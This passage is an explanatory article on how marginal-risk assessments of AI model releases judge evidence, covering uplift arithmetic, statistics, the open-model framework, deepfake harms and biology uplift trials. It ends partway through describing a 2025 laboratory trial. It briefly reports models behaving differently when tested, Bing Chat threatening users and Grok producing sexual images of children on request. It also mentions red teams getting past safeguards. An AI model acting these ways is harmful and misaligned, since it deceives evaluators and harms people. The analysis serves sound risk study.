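# What counts as a demonstrated risk in marginal-risk assessments of AI model releases

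## What marginal risk is and how an assessment tries to show it

A company that has trained a new AI model can keep it private, offer it through a website or a programming interface, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Before choosing, the company usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, most often with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on computer systems. But textbooks, search engines and older models already provide some help of that kind, so the company, a government or outside researchers ask what this particular release would add.

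A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk that exists once the model is out, whoever or whatever causes it. European transport regulation applies a similar idea when it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. The idea gained ground in AI after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Part of its appeal is practical. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare, and too dependent on circumstances, for anyone to put a firm number on the absolute risk, whereas a comparison can be informative even when both of the things compared are uncertain. However, a release's marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is very large.

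The result of an assessment depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the assessor compares the release. Williams and colleagues list several: human performance on the task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A fixed baseline stays at one date or one set of tools, such as the models of 2023, while a moving baseline includes new models as they come out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sees problems with both. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others release with weaker protections. A moving baseline reflects current conditions, but it lets many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

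Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. Usage varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for the gain of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. A threat model describes who would cause a harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The group is trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins, and is held back mainly by difficult laboratory techniques. With this much detail, testers know what to look for, which here is expert advice on laboratory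 technique that a beginner could follow.

Safeguards, the third term, are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who gets access. They belong in the assessment because people will use the model with whatever safeguards remain in place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to safeguard because users can remove the safeguards with further training and nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for developers of such models to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced adversary could make from the weights.

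### The arithmetic of added harm

Safety standards express risk as some combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The marginal version takes one type of actor at a time, multiplies three quantities, and adds up the results:

added expected harm = sum over actor types of (number of attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one type of actor attempts some attack 20 times a year, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success with existing tools and a 1.4% chance with the new model. The release raises the expected number of successes from 0.20 to 0.28 a year, an increase of 0.08, or one extra success every twelve and a half years. That same uplift adds 0.8 expected deaths a year if each success kills 10 people, and 800 if each kills 10,000.

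A developer could correctly report this change as "40% more" successes or as a rise of "0.4 percentage points". The first sounds far more alarming, but neither is much use without the starting rate and the number of attempts. On a starting rate of 50%, for example, 40% more successes would be a rise of 20 points. The choice of baseline can change the result just as much. If a rival's model has already raised the chance of success to 1.3%, the new release adds 0.1 points against that moving baseline, or 0.02 successes a year, even though the model and the attackers are the same as before.

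The formula also holds fixed the number of attempts and the harm per success, though a release could change both. A model that makes an attack look feasible may attract people who would never have tried. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI can collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages, which reduces the skill and time each step requires, so attacks become both more frequent and more successful. In the invented example, if attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year, expected successes would rise from 0.20 to 0.42, an increase of 0.22 rather than the 0.08 given by the simple formula. If the model also doubled the damage of each successful attack, the added harm would equal 0.64 of the old kind of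 success. An assessor can account for these changes by computing the full product with and without the release and subtracting, but this requires estimates of how attempts and damage would change, which a test of the model does not provide.

One type of actor can also affect another's chance of success. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tricks, from skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources close to a developer's own. A professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the result, which raises ordinary users' chances too. But defenders can use the same model to find and close weaknesses, which would lower the chance of success.

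### The evidence, from test scores to traced harm

Nobody measures the whole product of the factors directly. Most tests bear on one factor, the change in the chance of success, and some bear on it much more directly than others.

Benchmarks are theevidence furthest from real harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It measures what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that this is not yet a measure of risk. Benchmarks may be most useful for ruling out capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence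 of danger and would call for further tests. This reasoning assumes that the testers got the model's best performance, but they may have given it fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help out of the model. Unlike a fixed test, they can adapt their approach as they go. A single success shows that the model can give that help, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the result depends on who the specialists were, what instructions and tools they had, and how many rounds they ran. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. Red-teaming also usually lacks a comparison, so a virologist who gets a correct protocol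 out of a model learns that the model can produce it, but not whether a determined amateur with a search engine would have found it anyway.

Uplift studies make that comparison. In a paper-based study, researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with the baseline tools only, ask them for a written plan or answers to technical questions, and have experts grade the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the model. But people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured difference, and graders may reward text that is merely long and fluent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says a well-run trial gives "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

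Other uplift studies have participants do physical work, such as harmless laboratory procedures that resemble steps in making a weapon. These studies can reveal when a plan that looks good on paper fails in the laboratory, which matters because in the example threat model above, laboratory technique is the main obstacle. They are slow and expensive, they tend to be small, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. The volunteers also differ from attackers, who must work in secret and may have more time, more money and stronger motives.

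Records of real-world misuse provide evidence about the number of attempts, which experiments do not. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations. But such records seldom show what the same people would have achieved without the model. They are also incomplete, because a company can monitor its own service but not what people do with weights they have downloaded.

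The last kind of evidence is harm that investigators trace to a model. It proves that the harm is possible, though the investigators must still argue that it would not have happened without the model. For a rare catastrophe, this evidence also comes too late to be useful, and its absence means little. In the invented example, the chance of a year without a successful attack is about 82% before the release and 75% after it, so such a year is likely either way.

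So evidence from closer to the harm is not better in every respect. Uplift studies have a comparison group, which misuse records and traced harms lack, but they use stand-ins instead of real misuse or harm. Ziosi and colleagues list combining such different kinds of evidence into one risk estimate as an unsolved problem.

### Luck, sample size and the two errors

Uplift studies involve limited numbers of people, so their results depend partly on luck. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 5 of 50 people complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 10 of 50 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled, but if the model made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that probability is below one in twenty, so this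 result is not significant.

A result that is "not significant" does not show that there is no effect. The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Here it runs from about 4 percentage points worse with the model to about 24 points better, so the data are compatible with both a useless model and one that more than triples the success rate.

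Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true success rates were 10% and 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group would have less than a 30% chance of reaching significance. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 200 people in each group. Detecting the change from 1% to 1.4% in the earlier example would take nearly 12,000 in each group, more than any laboratory will recruit. Researchers instead choose stand-in tasks at which more people succeed, then argue from those results to conclusions about the real task. An assessment depends heavily on that argument, which significance tests don't check.

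An assessment can fail by leading a developer to restrict a harmless model, which deprives researchers, small companies and defenders of a useful tool, or by leading it to release a harmful one. With open weights, the developer can correct the first mistake by publishing the model later, but it can't undo the second because published weights can't be recalled.

There is disagreement about how strict the statistical threshold should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that chance alone should produce a result supporting a new claim less than one time in 200, because false findings in a young field set bad precedents. That makes sense for science in general, but a stricter threshold also means more missed effects. In the trial with 50 people in each group, it would cut the power from just under 30% to about 8%. If a finding of "no significant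 uplift" then counts as permission to release, the stricter threshold makes it easier to release a model that does add risk. The guidelines reduce this problem by asking researchers to report effect sizes with intervals and to grade the strength of evidence instead of labeling results significant or not significant.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers preferred a detailed description of how people work with the AI, partly because such studies do not currently feed a single go/no-go decision. That reason seems weak for a model release, since someone does eventually decide whether to release the model. But a description can show which step the model helped with, which a significance test cannot, and an argument from a stand-in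 task to a real attack depends on that information.

### Three senses of "demonstrated"

When developers or critics say that a risk has or has not been demonstrated, they can mean one of three things by "demonstrated". The evidence may show that the model adds some risk, however small. It may show that the risk exceeds a limit, such as a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Or it may only fail to rule out that the risk exceeds the limit. Developers and governments acted on all three between 2024 and 2026. The third is weaker than it sounds in a headline, but it has had large consequences. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

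The choice of meaning can reverse a decision. Suppose that the company's limit is an uplift of 15 points. The small trial above, with its interval from −4 to +24 points, does not show that any uplift exists, and it does not rule out an uplift above the limit. Now suppose that a much larger trial of another model gives an interval from 3 to 7 points. That trial shows that an uplift exists and that it is well below the limit. A company that restricts any model with a proven uplift would restrict only the second model, while a company that restricts any model not shown to be below the limit would restrict only the first.

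## The 2024 framework for open models and the harm that met its standard

In October 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Some researchers were warning that published weights would help people run scams, attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Others replied that open models supported research and competition, and that much of the dangerous information was already online. Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in February 2024, during this debate. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities, though some came from organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, GitHub and Mozilla.

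According to the 2024 paper that introduced the framework, the two sides of the debate over open models often talked past each other because they were assessing different things. One research group had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Another had pointed out that the same information was already public. Both were right, but neither had established how much the model added. The framework, which is based on threat modelling in computer security, lists what an analyst has to cover before claiming to know how much a model adds.

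### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues often illustrate the steps with spear-phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails tailored to the person who receives them.

1. Threat identification. The analyst sets out a threat model for one kind of misuse. A lone hacker and a state agency, for example, will use different methods.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens without open models? People were sending tailored scam emails long before language models could write them.
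3. Existing defences. These include technical measures, such as the filters built into email services, and legal ones, such as criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst looks for harm that open models add and that the existing defences don't stop. If a filter catches scam emails whoever wrote them, cheaper writing adds little.
5. Ease of defence. Defenders will respond to a new risk, sometimes with the help of the same models, so the analyst estimates how well they are likely to do.
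6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how quickly models will improve or how fast attackers will adapt.

The fourth step allows more than one baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with the internet, or with a closed model that people can use only through the developer's service. The paper warns against assuming that the closed model is safe, because users often get around its safeguards too.

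The fifth step makes the standard harder to meet than one that only measured uplift. It adds a forecast to the assessment, so an analyst who is optimistic about defenders can discount a risk that exists today because of a defence that nobody has built yet.

### Seven studies and their gaps

The authors then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded how well it covered each step. The table shows their grades, where "full" means the study clearly addressed the step, "part" means it partly addressed it and "none" means it left the step out.

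| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cyberattacks using malware | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | part | none | none | none |
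| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
| Intimate imagery | full | part | none | part | part | none |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Four did not address marginal risk, which was the point in dispute. The disinformation study, by Musser (2023), showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But it left out the cost of spreading propaganda, which includes running believable accounts and avoiding platforms' moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think this cost is probably much higher than the cost of writing. The biological study, by Gopal and colleagues (2023), did not compare the model with information available online.

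The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), was about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums the researchers examined. The study still earned its marks because most of the computer-generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, and the researchers could identify the harm these generators added. Offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused, or claim that real photographs were fake, and moderators and police would have more material to sort through to find children in danger.

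Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. Finding six of seven studies incomplete therefore doesn't disprove six of seven dangers. A "none" under marginal risk means that the study did not determine the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues also chose and graded the studies themselves, and they did not require a study to have compared open models with anything. So the table identifies gaps in a young literature but provides little evidence about how dangerous open models were.

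### Why fake intimate images counted and software flaws did not

To show the framework in use, the authors worked through two kinds of misuse themselves and reached opposite verdicts.

The first was non-consensual intimate imagery, here meaning sexual images made by digitally altering pictures of a real person without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and simpler face-swapping tools had spread during the 2010s. By 2020, users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The framework therefore required an account of what open models added to an already large problem.

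The paper concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk, based on four facts. People had used open models to make vast numbers of these images over the previous two years, and several incidents had led to what the paper calls "clear, demonstrated harm". Users could train an open model further on pictures of a particular person, so that it produced sexual images of that person on request. Once somebody had shared such a model, people with no skill in image editing could use it. Finally, the defences were weak. Users easily removed the safeguards on open models, which ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody could stop the models from spreading. Platforms could take down images and specially tailored models, but not in encrypted or anonymous channels.

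No experiment supported this conclusion, and nobody had estimated how many of the images people would have made with Photoshop anyway. The evidence was a set of real incidents and an explanation of why the new tool made them easier. That seems sufficient here because a person with a photograph and a tailored model can make the harmful image within moments, whereas a person with instructions for a weapon still has nearly all of the work to do. The explanation also covers the number of attempts, which a test of uplift would miss. Many of the people who type a name into a ready-made model would never have learned to use Photoshop.

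The second example was the automated discovery of software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The paper judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had good tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The paper reported no known evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to automate the search for malicious purposes. Keeping a model closed would also add little protection, because a request to find the weakness in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it. In the paper's test, both ChatGPT, which is closed, and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, spotted a recently reported flaw in a piece of code.

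But the verdict depended mainly on the defenders, who could run the same models on their own software before an attacker did and had better access to the systems that needed protecting. The paper's stated assumptions were that defenders would keep their lead in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tested those assumptions in 2026.

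Known victims support the first verdict. The second has much weaker support, an absence of known cases and a prediction about how organisations would behave, and it covers only the models of early 2024. The paper does include the prediction in writing, so later readers can check it, which is true of few of the studies graded under the framework.

### The imagery case after 2024

Later evidence mostly strengthened the first verdict. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai for tailored models that anyone could download. They found almost 35,000 intended to produce images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models about 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models examined more closely,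 96% depicted women. Someone with a powerful home computer could make such a model in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures.

Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many sexual deepfakes people made. Hawkins and colleagues worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons they generated no images. Some users may have wanted only a harmless picture of an actor, though many of the descriptions signaled a sexual purpose despite the websites' rules against it. The count also leaves out privately shared models, and one downloaded model can produce any number of images. For harm to actual people, Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake image.

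One finding by Hawkins and colleagues bears on the choice of baseline. People began to create deepfake models faster after the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image generator, in August 2024. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years and could already be used to make deepfakes, so an assessor using a moving baseline might have expected Flux to add very little risk. The finding doesn't prove that Flux caused the acceleration, since the practice was growing anyway and some users may simply have switched models. It does suggest that whether an existing model can already do something is a poor guide to how much more of it people will do with a better one.

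The United States later passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Victims can report platforms that fail to do so (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The duty extends to deepfakes, according to an FTC notice carried by Hays Post (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had thought this kind of defence feasible in 2024. It acts on images after someone has shared them and does not restrict the models.

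Victims have also sued the developers. Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a class action in 2026 against Elon Musk's AI company, known as xAI or SpaceXAI, over sexual images of minors made with its image generators. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that two more plaintiffs had joined and that the suit now also named Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), one plaintiff says that her stepfather used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her as a child. The complaint against Stability AI concerns its release of model weights. CyberScoop reports that the company is accused of publishing Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that its training data included child abuse material. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say that Stability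 AI's open-weight models then became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from a person in a photograph. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the case gets that far, the court may have to examine how much of the harm would have happened without the release, a question that the framework leaves to the assessor's judgement.

Grok complicates the comparison between open and closed models, because xAI runs it as a service and controls what it can produce. According to Techdirt, around the turn of 2026 Grok would undress people in photographs, including children, when users asked. A closed model with weak safeguards can therefore cause the same kind of harm as an open one, as Kapoor and colleagues had warned. Hosting did make it possible to report users afterwards. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases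 after the social network X had reported them, whereas nobody can send such reports about a model running on a private laptop. Even so, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of failing to share enough information with the authorities about one of the alleged perpetrators.

People also disagree about what the law should do about proven harm. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks such apps are bad and that people should shun those who use them, but he considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

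### The US government's answer in July 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, wrote the report that the executive order had asked for and organised it around marginal risks and benefits. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed one.

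NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggests building this monitoring around "leading indicators", measurements that warn of a risk before it arises. The most practical one is the ability of the best closed models, since open models tend to match them within months or years. Organisations that commented to the agency disagreed about how long this takes. The Center for AI Policy estimated around a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate.

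The idea addresses a weakness in any policy of waiting for evidence about open weights, since the evidence may arrive after the weights are public. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government has perhaps a year to decide what to do before an open model has it too. This works only if someone tests the closed models thoroughly and reports the results to the government, and if the government can act within the year.

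The agency wrote that even with a perfect forecast of model capabilities, measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult. It also noted that the executive order covered only large models, which left out many capable ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Size, it added, may be a poor guide to performance, especially for models that make images or video. The first versions of Stable Diffusion had roughly one billion parameters, so the open models with the best-documented record of harm were too small to meet the order's definition.

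A finding of "insufficient either way" favored publication in practice, because developers were already legally free to publish and anyone who wanted a restriction still had to produce the missing evidence. The plan to collect that evidence depended on the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) thought the revocation might permanently stall a proposed Commerce Department rule requiring developers to report on their models and computing power.

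### Who should have to prove what

By then marginal risk had become part of the argument about regulation. In September 2024 Bommasani, who co-led the framework, and sixteen other researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They said that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", and they recommended research on marginal risk for every kind of harm. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In December, less than a year after the framework appeared as a checklist for researchers, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they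 understood the marginal risks of AI.

Casper and colleagues object that this condition favours inaction, for reasons unrelated to the size of the risks. The companies that would face regulation hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid looking too closely, since an engineer's written warning can later become evidence in a lawsuit. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. Casper and colleagues compare the situation with the long campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which kept asking for more research to postpone regulation.

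They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may do with a model, from process regulation, which governs how the developer goes about it. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on publishing certain weights. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen aims that such rules could serve, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States fully met one of the fifteen in early 2025, by having a government AI institute.

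The argument about information is convincing. The comparison with tobacco is less convincing, since a company can profit from delay and still be right that a particular danger is unproven. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to companies that were not disclosed in the statement. This is a fair criticism of the statement, but not evidence that any risk is large.

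The case for a high standard rests on the harm that unwarranted restrictions could do. Bommasani and colleagues warn that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Restrictions on open models largely affect people who had no part in building them. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in early 2024. Few university groups or small companies could afford that, so most depend on weights that someone else publishes. Some proposed rules would have made developers responsible for what later users do with a model, which open developers have little means of controlling. Supporters of a high standard can also point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February to November 2019, partly for fear of mass disinformation. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during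 that time.

The GPT-2 episode can support either side. Researchers waited months for the largest version because of a danger that did not appear. But OpenAI could end the delay, and it could not have recalled the weights once they were released. For open weights, a short delay while testers look for evidence therefore seems easier to defend than a lasting ban, and it needs less proof. The 2024 statement does not draw this distinction, though its phrase "highly committal" is compatible with it.

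The two camps agree on a lot in practice. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency, reports of harmful incidents and perhaps a register of capable models. In 2025 many of the same people, with several new co-authors, published a longer article in *Science*. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents it as a call for governments to help build scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The article recommends that governments encourage testing before release and require major companies to disclose more about safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, counts predictions, models and simulations as evidence, as well as observed harm.

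People still disagree about how to treat a restriction while the evidence is coming in. Open weights also make the line between process and substance less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. One of their fifteen aims is for developers to monitor and report on how people use their models. This is mostly paperwork for a company that runs its model as a service, but a company that publishes weights can't see what people do on their own computers, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban on publishing. A looser version could require the kind of count that Hawkins and colleagues made from public download pages.

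Kapoor and colleagues claimed less for their framework than some who later invoked marginal risk. They wrote that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Their firmest finding was that open image generators added considerable risk of intimate imagery, but those generators also gave artists, designers and researchers tools they could adapt freely. Someone could accept the whole analysis and still think the release of Stable Diffusion either worthwhile or indefensible.

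The paper also says that the framework does not cover "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet thought of. An analyst can't begin the first step without naming a threat. A threat that people have named but never seen, such as an attack with a novel biological weapon, passes the first step, but there are no incidents to cite as evidence at the fourth. There had been many incidents involving intimate imagery by 2024, but Stability AI had published the first Stable Diffusion weights in August 2022. By the time the evidence met the standard, the models were on people's own computers, and according to the paper, the misuse could be expected to continue whatever safeguards later models had.

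## Controlled trials of AI help for biology novices

Researchers could study the victims of intimate imagery, but AI-assisted biological weapons had left no victims to study, so finding out what a language model adds required an experiment. Two studies came out in early 2024, at about the same time as the framework for open models. In both, some participants had the internet and a model, others had only the internet, and everyone produced written work. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Both were then used as evidence that the models of the time added no risk, although the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that there was no difference.

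### The first two studies, on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Both models dated from the summer of 2023.

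Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score was the square root of the product of its biological and operational scores, so that a high score on one could not hide a very low score on the other. The four teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and the eight with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

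The exercise had only 12 teams, so it could have detected only a large effect. The published scores give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Even with a 0.8-point gain, the average plan would have scored only 4.3, and a plan needed a 7 to count as "satisfactory". So the exercise is fairly good evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn poor plans into workable ones for teams like these, but it provides little evidence about smaller gains.

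A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added a team of people skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. (Only four experts scored it, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.) But its members based the biological part of their plan mainly on careful reading of scientific papers. Two other teams, which knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last even though they had a model. These teams were the closest to novices in the exercise, but no similar team worked without a model, so the study could not measure uplift for novices.

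LLM A also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested the models together with their safeguards, and its result does not apply to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger, with 100 participants. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI gave a randomly chosen half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

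Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected that part of this came from the model's tendency to write long answers. The answers were no more innovative and took no less time. The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its refusals.

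None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be above 90%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

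The psychologist Gary Marcus called the footnote's reasoning "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is meant to stop researchers from running test after test until one shows an effect, whereas here people with the model had done better in virtually every condition. He also thought that 0.88 points on a ten-point scale was a lot. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this dispute and raised the opposite concern, that even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement because both studies measured access to information and no participants made anything.

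Marcus was right that whether GPT-4 helps at all is a single question that doesn't need 50 separate tests. But choosing total accuracy as the measure after seeing the results is also a way of searching for a positive finding. Researchers usually avoid this by naming one main outcome before the study begins. OpenAI acknowledged that standard methods guard against false positives, while a false negative may be much more harmful in a warning system.

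### From "no significant difference" to "no added risk"

Mouton and colleagues themselves moved from one claim to the other. Their key findings begin with the absence of a significant difference between the plans. They then caution that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful. In the third point, they suggest that language models "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning, because the worrying answers they saw mostly repeated what was already online. RAND wrote in its summary of the study that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, though very little would have been measurable with 12 teams.

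Later writers relied on such summaries as well as the data. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and concluded that it suggested no immediate risk from current language models or biological design tools. They also called the existing studies nascent, often speculative and limited in method. That caveat is harder to repeat than the conclusion, but if the studies are that weak, they can't support much confidence in safety either.

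Mouton and colleagues set no threshold for calling the added risk substantial. OpenAI tried one, counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

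Both studies left out hands-on laboratory work, which many biologists consider the hardest part. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in 2024 that it would work with OpenAI on laboratory tests, it noted that earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. The first hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran one with 153. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

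The participants had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying some branch of biology. All of them received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models. Those 77 could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The internet-only group worked on computers that blocked AI tools. Between late June and late August 2025, both groups came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

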